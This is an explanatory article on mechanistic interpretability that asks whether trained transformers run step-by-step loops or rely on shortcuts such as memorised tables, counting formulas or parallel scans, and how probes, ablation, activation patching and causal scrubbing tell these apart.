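# Do trained transformers run loops? The mechanistic evidence and how it is tested

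## What would it mean for a transformer to run a loop?

A transformer is the kind of neural network at the core of essentially all large language models in use today. Many of the problems people give these models can be solved step by step, such as adding a column of figures or tracking a coin through a series of swaps between cups. A conventional program would solve them with a loop, which repeats one operation until the input runs out. Whether trained transformers do the same is a question in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what procedure a network follows by examining its weights and internal values.

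Training produces that procedure without anyone specifying it beforehand. It adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs match the training data, and any procedure that produces matching outputs will do. A model that answers correctly may therefore be repeating one operation, or doing something quite different that agrees with the loop on every input anyone has tried.

### The parts of a transformer

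Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the token's position. It then passes these vectors, one per token, through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and every layer's contribution so far. The stream only carries information between layers, and what one layer writes stays available to later ones unless a layer in between deletes it.

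A layer has two parts: attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads copy information between token positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read, takes the weighted average of what they hold, and adds that to the stream. Those weights make up the head's attention pattern. In models that generate text, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. The MLP then works on each position separately and can compute things that a weighted average cannot, such as whether two stored bits are equal. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

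A transformer applies the same number of layers to every token. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and each token goes through each layer once, whether the prompt contains two numbers to add or two hundred. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) accordingly treats the number of layers as a constant while the input may have any length. As *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts it, a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper. In one forward pass (a single run through all the layers), information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers.

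### One rule at every step

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, give the definition of a loop that fits this setting. An iterative algorithm starts from an initial state s_0, takes the inputs x_1, x_2 and so on one at a time, and updates the state by the same rule at every step:

s_t = F(s_(t-1), x_t)

The last state is the answer, and the ones before it are intermediate states.

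Their standard example is parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0, and F returns 0 if the state and the new input are equal and 1 if they differ. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the first input differs from the starting state, so the state becomes 1. The second input, 0, differs from the state, so the state stays at 1. The third input, 1, equals the state, so the state becomes 0. The last input, 1, differs from the state, so the state ends at 1, which is correct because the list has three 1s.

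A person working through a loop keeps the current state in mind. A transformer has no obvious place to keep it, because a layer cannot read its own output. After a layer computes s_1, it cannot apply the same rule to s_1 to get s_2. If the model does run a loop, it must carry the state from one step to the next some other way.

### Where a loop could live

One candidate for the loop is the stack of layers. Layer 1 computes s_1 and writes it to the residual stream, layer 2 reads s_1 and computes s_2, and so on. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer with T layers can copy a T-step procedure this way. At one step per layer, a 32-layer model can run at most 32 steps. A layer could perform several steps at once, but its width would then have to grow exponentially with the number of steps unless it exploited some structure in the task.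 In an ordinary, or "untied", transformer, each layer also has its own weights, so training would have to build the rule F separately in each one. "Loop" here can only mean the same operation repeated across layers, as if a programmer wrote an instruction out 32 times instead of using a loop command.

A loop can also run through the text that the model generates. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps as tokens before its answer. For the list above, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, and each new forward pass would read the latest state from the text together with the next input. Every pass uses the same weights, so the model needs only one copy of the rule, and T generated tokens give T passes through the whole stack. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, the extra passes add depth whatever the tokens mean. But they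 can continue a loop only if the tokens carry its state. He et al. prove that if the chain is replaced with something independent of its content, such as filler tokens, accuracy cannot exceed the best that a constant-depth computation achieves on the task.

Some models are designed to loop. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), writes each pass as h_(r+1) = F_θ(h_r), where h_r is the set of internal vectors after r passes and θ is the weights, which are the same in every pass. A 12-layer block that runs twice has an effective depth of 24, with half the distinct layers of an ordinary 24-layer model. The vectors carry the state from one pass to the next, so it need never appear as text.

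A looped transformer repeats an operation by construction, but that operation need not be one step of the task. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore distinguishes the number of state changes a problem requires from the number of times the model applies its block. One application of the block updates every position in the sequence simultaneously, so it may accomplish many steps of the task or only part of one.

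*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows how much the number of written steps can differ from the number of passes through a loop. To compute (a + b) × (c + d), a chain of thought can do the three operations one at a time, writing down each result. A sufficiently wide looped transformer can do both additions in one pass and the multiplication in the next. In general, the paper's constructions need a number of written steps proportional to the number of operations, but a number of passes proportional only to the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each depends on the one before.

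Loops over tokens and loops over passes can also replace each other. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a model in which L passes of a shared block replace L consecutive written steps, so that only every L-th state appears as a token. This shortens the written chain by a factor of L but leaves the amount of serial work unchanged. The length of a visible chain of thought therefore doesn't reliably show how many steps the model took, at least in models with this architecture.

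### Other routes to the right answer

The simplest alternative to a loop is a memorised table. Parity on four bits has 16 possible inputs, and a network could store the answer to each, such as 1 for 1011 and 0 for 1010. It would then look up the answer instead of updating a state step by step. Liu and colleagues point out that a network of constant depth can always do this, though it must be exceptionally wide, because each extra bit doubles the number of entries. At 20 bits the table has more than a million. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for correct answers on short inputs and on problems that appear often in the training data, but a poor one elsewhere.

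A network may instead have found a one-step formula. To get the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, it can count the ones and take the remainder after dividing by two. There are three ones, so the remainder is 1. An attention head that spreads its weights evenly over the list computes the average of the bits, here 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives the count. The MLP then has to take the remainder. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer can do the whole job. But Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity for inputs of every length, and that two layers are the minimum. The results are compatible because they allow different MLPs. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, observes that one attention layer is enough if the network after it may grow with the input, whereas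 Kozachinskiy and colleagues hold its size fixed. The remainder flips between 0 and 1 each time the count rises by one, so a longer list requires a function with more flips.

A parallel scan also uses intermediate results, but different ones from the loop's. It first combines neighbours in pairs, so 1 and 0 give 1, and 1 and 1 give 0. Then it combines those two results, 1 and 0, to get 1. This takes two rounds, where the loop took four steps, and a list of a thousand bits would take ten rounds. Along the way, the scan computes the parity of the third and fourth bits alone, which the loop never needs. For other tasks, the network would combine changes of state, such as "flip it" or "leave it alone", instead of bits. Liu and colleagues prove that some version of this procedure exists for every task with a finite set of states.

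The saving in layers is large. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how long an input a transformer of fixed depth can handle on regular languages, the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check, such as parity. Their construction handles strings of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and up to about 440,000 with 80, which is roughly four more layers for each doubling of the length. A loop that ran one step per layer would handle only 32 symbols with 32 layers and 80 symbols with 80.

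The remaining alternative is a collection of crude rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found such a collection in four language models that they gave short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, one neuron (a single unit of an MLP) becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the operands or the result, and the small increases add up to give 158 the highest score. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. This process does not resemble column-by-column subtraction with borrowing, nor is it a table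 of stored answers, since each rule covers many problems.

The loop, the table, the formula and the scan all return 1 for the input 1, 0, 1, 1, and a good enough set of rules of thumb would too. All five can score perfectly on test inputs that resemble the training data. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network or find inputs for which they give different outputs.

### What the difference predicts

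Each mechanism fails under different conditions. A table fails on inputs longer than those it stores. A formula fails once the count exceeds the range over which the MLP learned to take remainders. A set of rules of thumb fails when too few of the rules apply, which can happen even on a short input if it is unusual. A loop across layers fails when the computation needs more steps than the layers can perform. A loop over generated tokens can in principle continue as long as the model keeps generating tokens and can still locate the next input.

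Experiments support the general picture. The shallow transformers that Liu and colleagues trained learned shortcuts that did well on familiar lengths and poorly on unseen ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained to multiply out lists of 8 to 128 elements from a finite group, a family of tasks that includes parity. Models that wrote down the running product after each element solved every length. Models that had to answer without writing these intermediate results were accurate only up to a certain length, which increased with more layers. This does not by itself distinguish a loop across layers from a parallel scan, since both run out of layers when the list is long enough. The rate of improvement would better distinguish them, because an extra layer gives a loop one more step, whereas a few extra layers double the length a scan can handle.

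The mechanism also determines whether extra passes or extra written steps will help. They help a model that has more steps to perform, but not one that has looked the answer up. Even for a loop, the amount of computation has to match the task. When He and colleagues trained models to write chains of various fixed lengths, only the models that wrote one step per element solved the problem.

Results on language models are harder to interpret. Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 12-layer block run twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for an ordinary 24-layer model trained on the same amount of text. But the looped model was worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.90 against 7.40. Repetition evidently changed what the model was good at, but the scores don't show what the second pass was doing.

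### What weights can express and what training finds

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose weights by hand that make a transformer run a loop. They divide the input sequence into a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad, and feed the network's output back in as its next input. Their basic machine has one instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to command C. Otherwise, it moves to the next line. For example, if A holds 3 and B holds 5, the first execution stores 2 at B and the program moves to the next line. A second execution would store −1 at B and trigger the jump.

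This one instruction, used repeatedly, is enough to build a universal computer. The network copies the relevant numbers from memory to the scratchpad, computes with them there, writes the result back and determines which command comes next. This takes nine layers with two attention heads each. Versions that invert matrices or train a small neural network take 13 layers. The depth depends only on what one instruction requires, so a longer program needs more passes but not more layers.

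Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 might conceivably use similar subroutines, but caution that their own design has nothing in common with the way real models are trained. The same caution applies to most constructions of this type, which tend to depend on favorable assumptions. Zhou and Lu start from a memory that already holds the right entries and do not count the work needed to fill it. Several earlier constructions for parity relied on features that ordinary models lack, such as position codes that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute parity without these features, using four layers of a fairly standard design.

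A modest transformer can express parity, but training seldom finds such a solution, and those it finds on short inputs do not carry over to longer ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that flipping any single bit flips the answer. They prove that a transformer this sensitive to every input must have weights at an isolated point in the space of possible settings. On long inputs, a tiny random change to those weights produces a different function, usually a much less sensitive one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to find such a point. The difficulty disappears when the model can write out intermediate steps, because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous state and the next input.

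The gap between what transformers can express and what they learn in training is smaller in some cases than in others. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard regular languages and found that the depth needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the input length, close to what their theory requires. Limits on what an architecture can express are therefore useful for ruling out explanations. For example, no 32-layer model can take a hundred steps at one step per layer. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that a particular trained model has them, and the only way to find out is to examine that model.

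## Which tests separate a loop from a shortcut?

The cheapest test is to try inputs on which a loop and a suspected shortcut give different answers. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed a task that suits this approach. LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations, presents a chain of assignments in shuffled order:

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b

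The model must report the value of every variable. A loop starts from a = 1 and repeatedly computes a variable that depends on one already solved, giving b = −1, then c = −1, then d = 1.

A quicker way to find d is to count the minus signs, without working out b or c. The last variable in a chain is the only one that appears once, and each minus sign flips the value, so d is 1 if the total number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two, so d is 1. This is parity again, with minus signs in place of 1s.

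Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn this shortcut first. They trained two 12-layer models, BERT and ALBERT, to report all the variables in chains of 12. BERT is an untied transformer, while ALBERT is a looped one because it reuses one layer's weights throughout. Accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others, whereas a model learning to follow the chain should master the early variables first and the last one last. Accuracy on the last variable later fell, then recovered together with the rest, which fits a switch from counting to a method that works for every variable.

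Small changes to the input can test whether a model is just counting minus signs. In a = +1; b = −a; b = −a, the repeated clause leaves b at −1, but counting the two minus signs gives +1. Branching chains also work: in a = +1; b = −a; c = −a, both b and c are −1, but the count again gives +1. Passing these tests rules out only this shortcut. Failing them doesn't prove that the model counts, because a model that has never seen a repeated clause may fail because the format is unfamiliar.

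### A task in which order matters

Counting works in LEGO because the order of the minus signs makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a version in which the order of operations matters. It uses the dihedral group D3, the six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it lands on its own outline. The rotation r0 leaves the triangle where it is, r1 turns it by 120 degrees and r2 by 240. The flips s0, s1 and s2 each turn it over about a different axis. Any two of these moves in a row have the same effect as one of the six, so a loop can update its state with a table of 6 × 6 = 36 entries.

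For example, r1 · s0 = s1, but s0 · r1 = s2, so knowing which moves occurred is no longer enough to determine the result. A loop that evaluates r0 · r1 · s0 · s2 from left to right goes through the intermediate results r1 and s1 and ends at r2.

This version still has shortcuts, though they are less obvious. An even number of flips always leaves the triangle face up, so counting flips shows whether the answer is a rotation or a flip and cuts six options to three. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, also point out that a fixed number of layers can solve the problem at any length. (They describe it as reordering three objects, which is the same group.) One way is to add up the subscripts, but subtract the subscript of any move with an odd number of flips before it, and take the remainder after dividing by three. For r0 · r1 · s0 · s2, that is 0 + 1 + 0 −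 2 = −1, which leaves a remainder of 2. The two flips make the answer a rotation, so it is r2. A network could do this with two rounds of counting and never compute a running state. Correct answers on D3 therefore do not establish a loop, and the remaining tests have to use the model's internal values.

### What a loop looks like from inside

If a model performs one step of the loop per layer, each new input pushes the current state deeper into the layers, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu note in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026). The first layer at which each step's state is readable, plotted against the step number, then forms a staircase.

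Order alone does not identify a loop, because a parallel scan also finishes the early states first. In the scan that Li and colleagues describe, each layer doubles the stretch of input that each position has covered. Given eight moves, the scan has the result of the first two after one layer, of the first three and first four after two layers, and of all eight after three. A loop takes seven layers and finishes one new state in each. The number of new states per layer therefore stays constant in the loop and grows in the scan. With only four moves, the two are hard to tell apart, because the loop finishes its states after layers 1, 2 and 3, and the scan after layers 1, 2 and 2.

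In a loop, each state should also matter only until the model has used it to compute the next one. Destroying s_3 before the model computes s_4 should ruin the answer, but destroying it afterwards should not. A model that computes the states but gets its answer some other way can have a perfect staircase and still fail this test.

### Reading attention patterns

Attention patterns show where information could have travelled. Researchers run the model on many inputs, record each head's attention weights and average them by role, such as "from each clause to the one before it". In a loop, the position that computes a state must attend to the position that holds the previous state. A head that counts spreads its weights evenly over the inputs. In a scan, positions attend one place back, then two, then four. A memorised table needs all the inputs in one place, so the final position has to collect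 them.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, compared small ALBERT and BERT models, with six layers and one head per layer, on LEGO chains. In ALBERT, tokens mostly attended to the preceding clause, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, tokens throughout the sequence attended to a single token in the first clause. The models' accuracy fits this difference. After training on chains of four variables, ALBERT models with at least six layers were nearly perfect on a fifth variable, while BERT models generally failed on it.

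Redman and colleagues caution that causal tests are still needed to confirm the loop. An attention pattern does not show what a head copies, or whether any later layer uses it. A model can also have a suitable pattern without having learned the task. Zhang and colleagues found that in a BERT model trained on ordinary text but never on LEGO, some heads already linked repeated occurrences of the same token, and others linked neighbouring tokens. A loop over LEGO clauses needs the first kind of link to find a variable's other occurrence and the second to carry its value across the clause. Attention to a single token is just as ambiguous, since many heads in the same model attended to the markers at the start and end of the text, which have no role in LEGO.

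### Decoding the intermediate states

A linear probe tests whether a state is present at a given layer. Researchers save the model's vectors at that layer for many inputs, train a simple classifier to predict the state from the vector, and score it on new inputs. Repeating this for every layer and every step produces the data for the staircase plot.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow arrows around a ring of 16 nodes for a given number of hops. For every probe, they trained a second one on the same vectors with the labels shuffled, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. They call the difference selectivity. For example, if the real probe scores 0.80 and the shuffled one 0.10, selectivity is 0.70. They counted a node as readable if its selectivity was at least 0.5. No shuffled probe scored above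 0.19, and guessing would score about 0.06.

Shuffling shows how well a probe can score when the vectors have no real connection to the labels. But if a vector holds all the inputs, a probe might compute a state from them that the model never computes, and shuffling does not rule this out. Probing an untrained copy of the model partly checks for this, and in Sesodia and colleagues' experiment those probes stayed within 0.008 of chance.

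Li and colleagues derive what probes should find under each mechanism. For a sequence of T steps, a loop makes a fraction l/T of the states readable by layer l, and a scan makes a fraction 2^l/T readable. A method with a fixed number of layers makes all the states readable at the same depth. In a mixed procedure, parity (even or odd) becomes readable early, and the full state becomes readable at the same layers as in a scan. If the model uses a memorised table, a probe can find only the answer.

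Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on LEGO. The relation between layers and resolved variables was not perfectly linear in either model, but it was closer to linear in ALBERT, which they took as a sign that ALBERT is biased towards a loop. A loop that resolves one variable per layer would need 20 layers for a chain of 20 variables, yet their 12-layer models generalised better when the chains grew from 12 variables to 20. This trend was strongest in the BERT model that had trained on text. Zhang and colleagues concede that these models might not be running the step-by-step procedure.

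Even when probes can clearly read successive states at successive depths, they show only that the states are present, not that the model uses them. In Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, probes could still read a node for about two passes after the model had moved on to the next one.

The logit lens doesn't use a trained classifier. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. The predictions are the same as for probes, but a positive result is stronger evidence because the lens can't learn the computation itself. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, stopping after four passes produced the fourth node on the route, stopping after five produced the fifth, and so on. The fourth node received a probability of 0.53, and the seventh a probability of 1.00. Nodes the model had already passed never received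 a probability above 0.10.

A negative result from the lens is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The output layer can read a state only if the model stores it in the same form as a final answer, but the model may store it in another form and convert it later. Sesodia and colleagues found every hop with the lens in only one seed for each number of passes they tested, while probes found every hop in most seeds.

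### Destroying a state

Ablation tests whether the model's answer depends on an internal value by overwriting that value during a run and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers can replace the value with zeros, its average over many inputs, or, in resampling, its value from another input chosen at random.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling over zeros or averages, because those can be values the model never encounters in normal use. For instance, the average of six triangle positions is not a triangle position. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the unusual input to the next layer rather than the missing information. Resampling keeps the value within its normal range and removes only its connection to the current input.

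If a model runs a loop on D3, resampling s_3 by replacing it with a random state before the model uses it should reduce accuracy to about 17%. The random state will match the original about one time in six, and two different states always lead to different answers after the same remaining moves. Replacing s_3 after the model has computed s_4 should leave accuracy unchanged.

A model that uses a memorised table or the two rounds of counting keeps no running state, so overwriting the positions where a loop would store one should do little damage, provided the model can still read the original inputs. A scan is harder to rule out because it stores the combined effect of each block of moves until it merges that block with another. Its values, like a loop's, are therefore essential up to a certain layer and useless after it. The timing differs, since a scan over eight moves finishes after three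 layers.

Ablation can also miss a value that the model normally relies on if another component takes over when the first one fails. The timing is informative only until the repeated computation settles and the state stops changing.

### Swapping in a state from another run

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with a specific alternative and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. The reasoning is that an algorithm explains a network only if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching values in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory.

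Suppose one run of a D3 model has reached r0 and has s2 still to apply, so its answer will be s2. A second run, the donor, has reached s1 and has r1 still to apply, so its answer will be s0. If we copy the donor's state into the first run, a loop would apply the first run's remaining move to s1 and output s1 · s2 = r2, which is neither run's own answer. If the copied vector already contained the donor's final answer, the output would be s0 instead.

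When a test copies a state from one run into another to separate a loop from a shortcut, the two runs should have different moves left. Sesodia and colleagues first copied states between runs on the same ring that started from different nodes. The model then gave the donor run's answer every time, as long as the copying happened after the second pass in two seeds, or after the sixth in a third. A loop would produce this result, but so would a vector that already held the donor's answer. When the donor came from a different ring, only one of five seeds reached the node that a loop would reach.

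Li and colleagues use a version called prefix patching, which tracks how far information has travelled. They change the first move in a sequence, so that the final answer changes too. Then they restore the original vectors at one layer, from the first position up to some cut-off, and measure how much of the original answer comes back:

(D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the new one. If D is 5 in the original run, −5 in the changed run and 4 after patching, the score is 0.9.

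In a loop, the effect of the first move spreads by one position per layer, so restoring the answer requires restoring about four positions at layer 4 and about five at layer 5. In a scan, the number of positions roughly doubles with each layer. If the model uses a method of fixed depth, the effect reaches the last position within a few layers, and after that, restoring anything less than the whole sequence has no effect. A memorised table should give much the same result, since it also combines the inputs early.

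Patching shows that the copied values affect the output, but not which information in them is responsible. A single vector can hold the running state along with the position, the most recent move and other information.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing narrows this down by testing a complete explanation at once. The researcher specifies which quantity each part of the network computes and which parts do not matter. The procedure then makes every swap the explanation permits. It replaces each value that supposedly represents a quantity with the value from another input on which that quantity is the same, and it replaces values that supposedly do not matter with values from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

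For example, r1 · s0 and r2 · s2 both equal s1. If the model keeps only the running state after two moves, its vector at that point should be interchangeable between sequences that begin in these two ways. A model that doesn't use this vector would also pass, because swapping it changes nothing. The explanation must therefore include the claim that the earlier moves affect the answer only through this vector, so that the procedure scrambles any other routes too. A model that uses a memorised table then fails. A scan also fails if the swaps preserve the running state but change the combined effect of a block that the scan still needs.

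Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, who applied the method to a model that searches trees, summarise the result as a score:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. With 16 possible answers, L_random is ln 16, or 2.77. If the intact model has a loss of 0.02 and the scrubbed one 0.08, the score is (0.08 − 2.77) / (0.02 − 2.77), or about 0.98. A score of 1 means the swaps don't increase the loss, and 0 means the scrubbed model does no better than guessing.

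The score can stay high despite a real drop in performance. In this example the loss has quadrupled, and the typical probability of the correct answer has dropped from about 98% to 92%. The score also depends on the baseline. Redwood Research sets this baseline by shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which gives a confident model a higher loss than uniform guessing would. If that raised L_random from 2.77 to 5, a scrubbed loss of 1 would score 0.80 instead of 0.64.

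More detailed explanations permit more swaps and tend to score lower. Redwood Research tested its explanation of a small model that checks whether brackets balance. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it specified what one group of heads reads, 84% when it specified what a different head reads, and 72% when it specified both. A low score means that something in the explanation is missing or wrong, but an incorrect explanation can still score high. In particular, scrubbing cannot distinguish between two quantities that always vary together in the test data.

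The table compares the predictions for a loop that performs one step per layer. The predictions for probes and prefix patching follow Li and colleagues, except those for a memorised table.

| Test | Loop across layers | Memorised table | Counting at fixed depth | Parallel scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Reads the previous state | Final position collects the inputs | Weights spread over the inputs | Reads 1, 2, 4… places back |
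| Probe or logit lens | One more state per layer | Only the answer | All states at the same depth | Twice as many states per layer |
| Ablating a state before its use | Answer fails | Little effect | Little effect | Answer fails if a block is still needed |
| Prefix needed to restore the answer | One position more per layer | Whole sequence after an early layer | Whole sequence after an early layer | Doubles per layer |
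| Scrubbing with equal running states | Score near 1 | Low once other routes are scrambled | Low once other routes are scrambled | Low when the blocks differ |

Collections of rules of thumb have no column because they make no general prediction. Their signature depends on which rules the model has learned.

### A worked example: six moves of a triangle

A small experiment in Brendan Long's LessWrong post *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* (2026) shows how these tests work together. Long set out to train a model to run a serial procedure and then check that it does. Long started with the plus-and-minus version of LEGO, but the model quickly learned to solve it by counting minus signs, which requires only one layer.

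Long then switched to D3, with sequences of six moves. A loop can reuse the same 36-entry table at each step. A model that memorises whole sequences needs an entry for each of the 6^6 = 46,656 possible sequences, since each move has six options. That is 1,296 times as many entries, but a small network can still store them.

The post compares two untied models with eight layers, six heads per layer and vectors of 96 numbers. Both learned the same task from data with the same mix of sequence lengths. Model B trained to predict every token in the sequence, as is standard for language models. Model A trained only on the final answer until it reached 100% accuracy, then on every token.

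Long applied the logit lens at the markers between the moves and at the one before the answer, where a loop might keep its running state. In model A, the six expected values appeared in an irregular staircase, at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The second value was barely above chance, at 26% against 17%. The fourth and fifth appeared at the same layer, which leaves no layer in between for the model to compute one from the other. Long suspects that the model handles the fifth step with a combined lookup table and performs the others one at a time. In model B, no intermediate value rose above chance, and the answer began to emerge at layer 3, too early for six steps in series.

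For each marker, Long worked out the last layer at which a serial procedure could still need the state there. Ablating the marker by zeroing its vectors after that layer left both models at about 100% accuracy. Zeroing them at that layer destroyed model A's accuracy but not model B's. However, model A partly recovered from the damage at an early marker and seemed to use a different procedure at a late one.

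Together, the two tests give good evidence that model A depends on its intermediate states. Zeros are unnatural values and might have disrupted any network, but model B tolerated them at the same layer and model A tolerated them later on. The evidence that model A combines them one at a time is weaker. The slow climb to layer 5 favours a loop, because a scan over six moves would need only three rounds, but the merged step shows that the model does not apply one rule uniformly. Copying in a state from a run with different remaining moves, as in the patching example, would test the rule directly.

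Long concludes that model B memorised the full table, but this is less certain. The two rounds of counting described earlier would also leave no running states for the lens to find, and would still work after the zeroing. The tests therefore show only that model B does not use a chain of states at those markers.

Several training choices favoured the serial procedure. Untied models trained on every token from the start always ended up like model B. Training only on the answer helped, possibly because it left the other positions free to hold intermediate values, but untied models then tended to compress a partial version of the procedure into their last three layers. Long got further by also weighting sequences in proportion to the square of their length. Models that learned the serial procedure in the answer-only phase kept it when later trained on every token. Sharing weights between layers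 made the procedure much easier to learn, without the extra weighting for long sequences, but these models also failed to learn it when trained on every token from the start.

None of this worked reliably. The same recipe gave different results with different seeds, and Long describes the outcomes as usual or inconsistent without giving success rates. Long speculates that an untied model trained on every token might learn the serial procedure with enough data, but did not test this because of the cost.

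## How do attention patterns show a loop that runs over generated tokens?

A model that writes its states out as tokens needs only one copy of the rule, unlike Long's untied models. Cabannes and colleagues worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could run this kind of loop, then trained small models to see whether they would learn the same circuit. They call the circuit an iteration head, although it consists of two attention heads and the MLPs that follow them.

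### A circuit designed by hand

The model reads the inputs x_1 to x_L, then a marker for the end of the input, and then writes the states s_1 to s_L one at a time. To write s_t, it needs the previous state and the next input, x_t. The previous state is the latest token, so the residual stream already holds it at the position where the model makes its prediction. (At the first step, the marker stands in for s_0.) Finding x_t is harder because it always lies L places back, and L changes from one problem to the next.

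The circuit therefore has to work out t. The marker is at position L + 1 and the latest state is at position L + t, which gives

t = (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1

The first layer's head attends to the marker, wherever it is, and copies the marker's position code into the current vector, which already holds the code for the current position. The first MLP takes the difference between the two positions to get t. The second layer's head then attends to position t and copies x_t. The vector now holds s_(t-1) and x_t, and the second MLP computes F(s_(t-1), x_t), which the model writes as the next token.

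For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the marker is at position 5, and the circuit runs as follows.

| Step t | Current position | Position to look up | Input found | Previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (the marker) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the fourth step, the current position is 9 and the subtraction gives 5, which is the marker's position. The second MLP could use this as its signal to stop.

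Only the second MLP depends on the task. The heads perform the same operations whether F is parity, copying or multiplication, so their attention patterns should not depend on the input values. A loop across layers would require a head to attend to the previous state, but neither head needs to do so here. In the original circuit, the second head retrieves the next input, so *Opening the Black Box* is imprecise when it describes an iteration head as attending to "Step 4" to generate "Step 5".

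### What training found

Cabannes and colleagues trained models on copying, parity and a polynomial task. In copying, F(s, x) = x, so each state is the latest input bit. In the polynomial task, F(s, x) is the remainder when s·x + 1 is divided by 11. If the state is 4 and the next input is 3, s·x + 1 is 13, so the new state is 2. The models had two layers with one head each and used vectors of 128 numbers. They trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on random sequences of 1 to 32 inputs.

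Models trained only on parity or only on copying learned the predicted patterns. In the first layer, every position from the marker onwards attended to the marker, which appears as a vertical line on a plot of the attention weights. In the second layer, each position attended to the input it needed next, which appears as a diagonal line. For a given length, the patterns barely varied with the input bits, as expected if the heads attend by position alone.

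To compare many models, the researchers reduced each pattern to a peakiness score. For every state the model writes, they took the weight each head gives to the token the circuit requires (the marker for the first head, x_t for the second). A head's score is the fraction of these weights that exceed one half. If the second head gives x_1 to x_4 weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is 0.75. A position's weights add up to 1, so a weight above one half means the head reads more from that token than from all the others combined. However, a weight of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99, even though at 0.51 almost half of what the head copies comes from other tokens.

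### Imposing and removing the patterns

A high peakiness score shows where the heads attend, but not whether the model depends on that attention. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by editing the attention weights. When they imposed the ideal patterns and set every other route to zero, accuracy stayed perfect, so these two routes are sufficient. Accuracy fell close to chance when they removed either the first head's focus on the marker or the second head's focus on x_t, so the model needs both.

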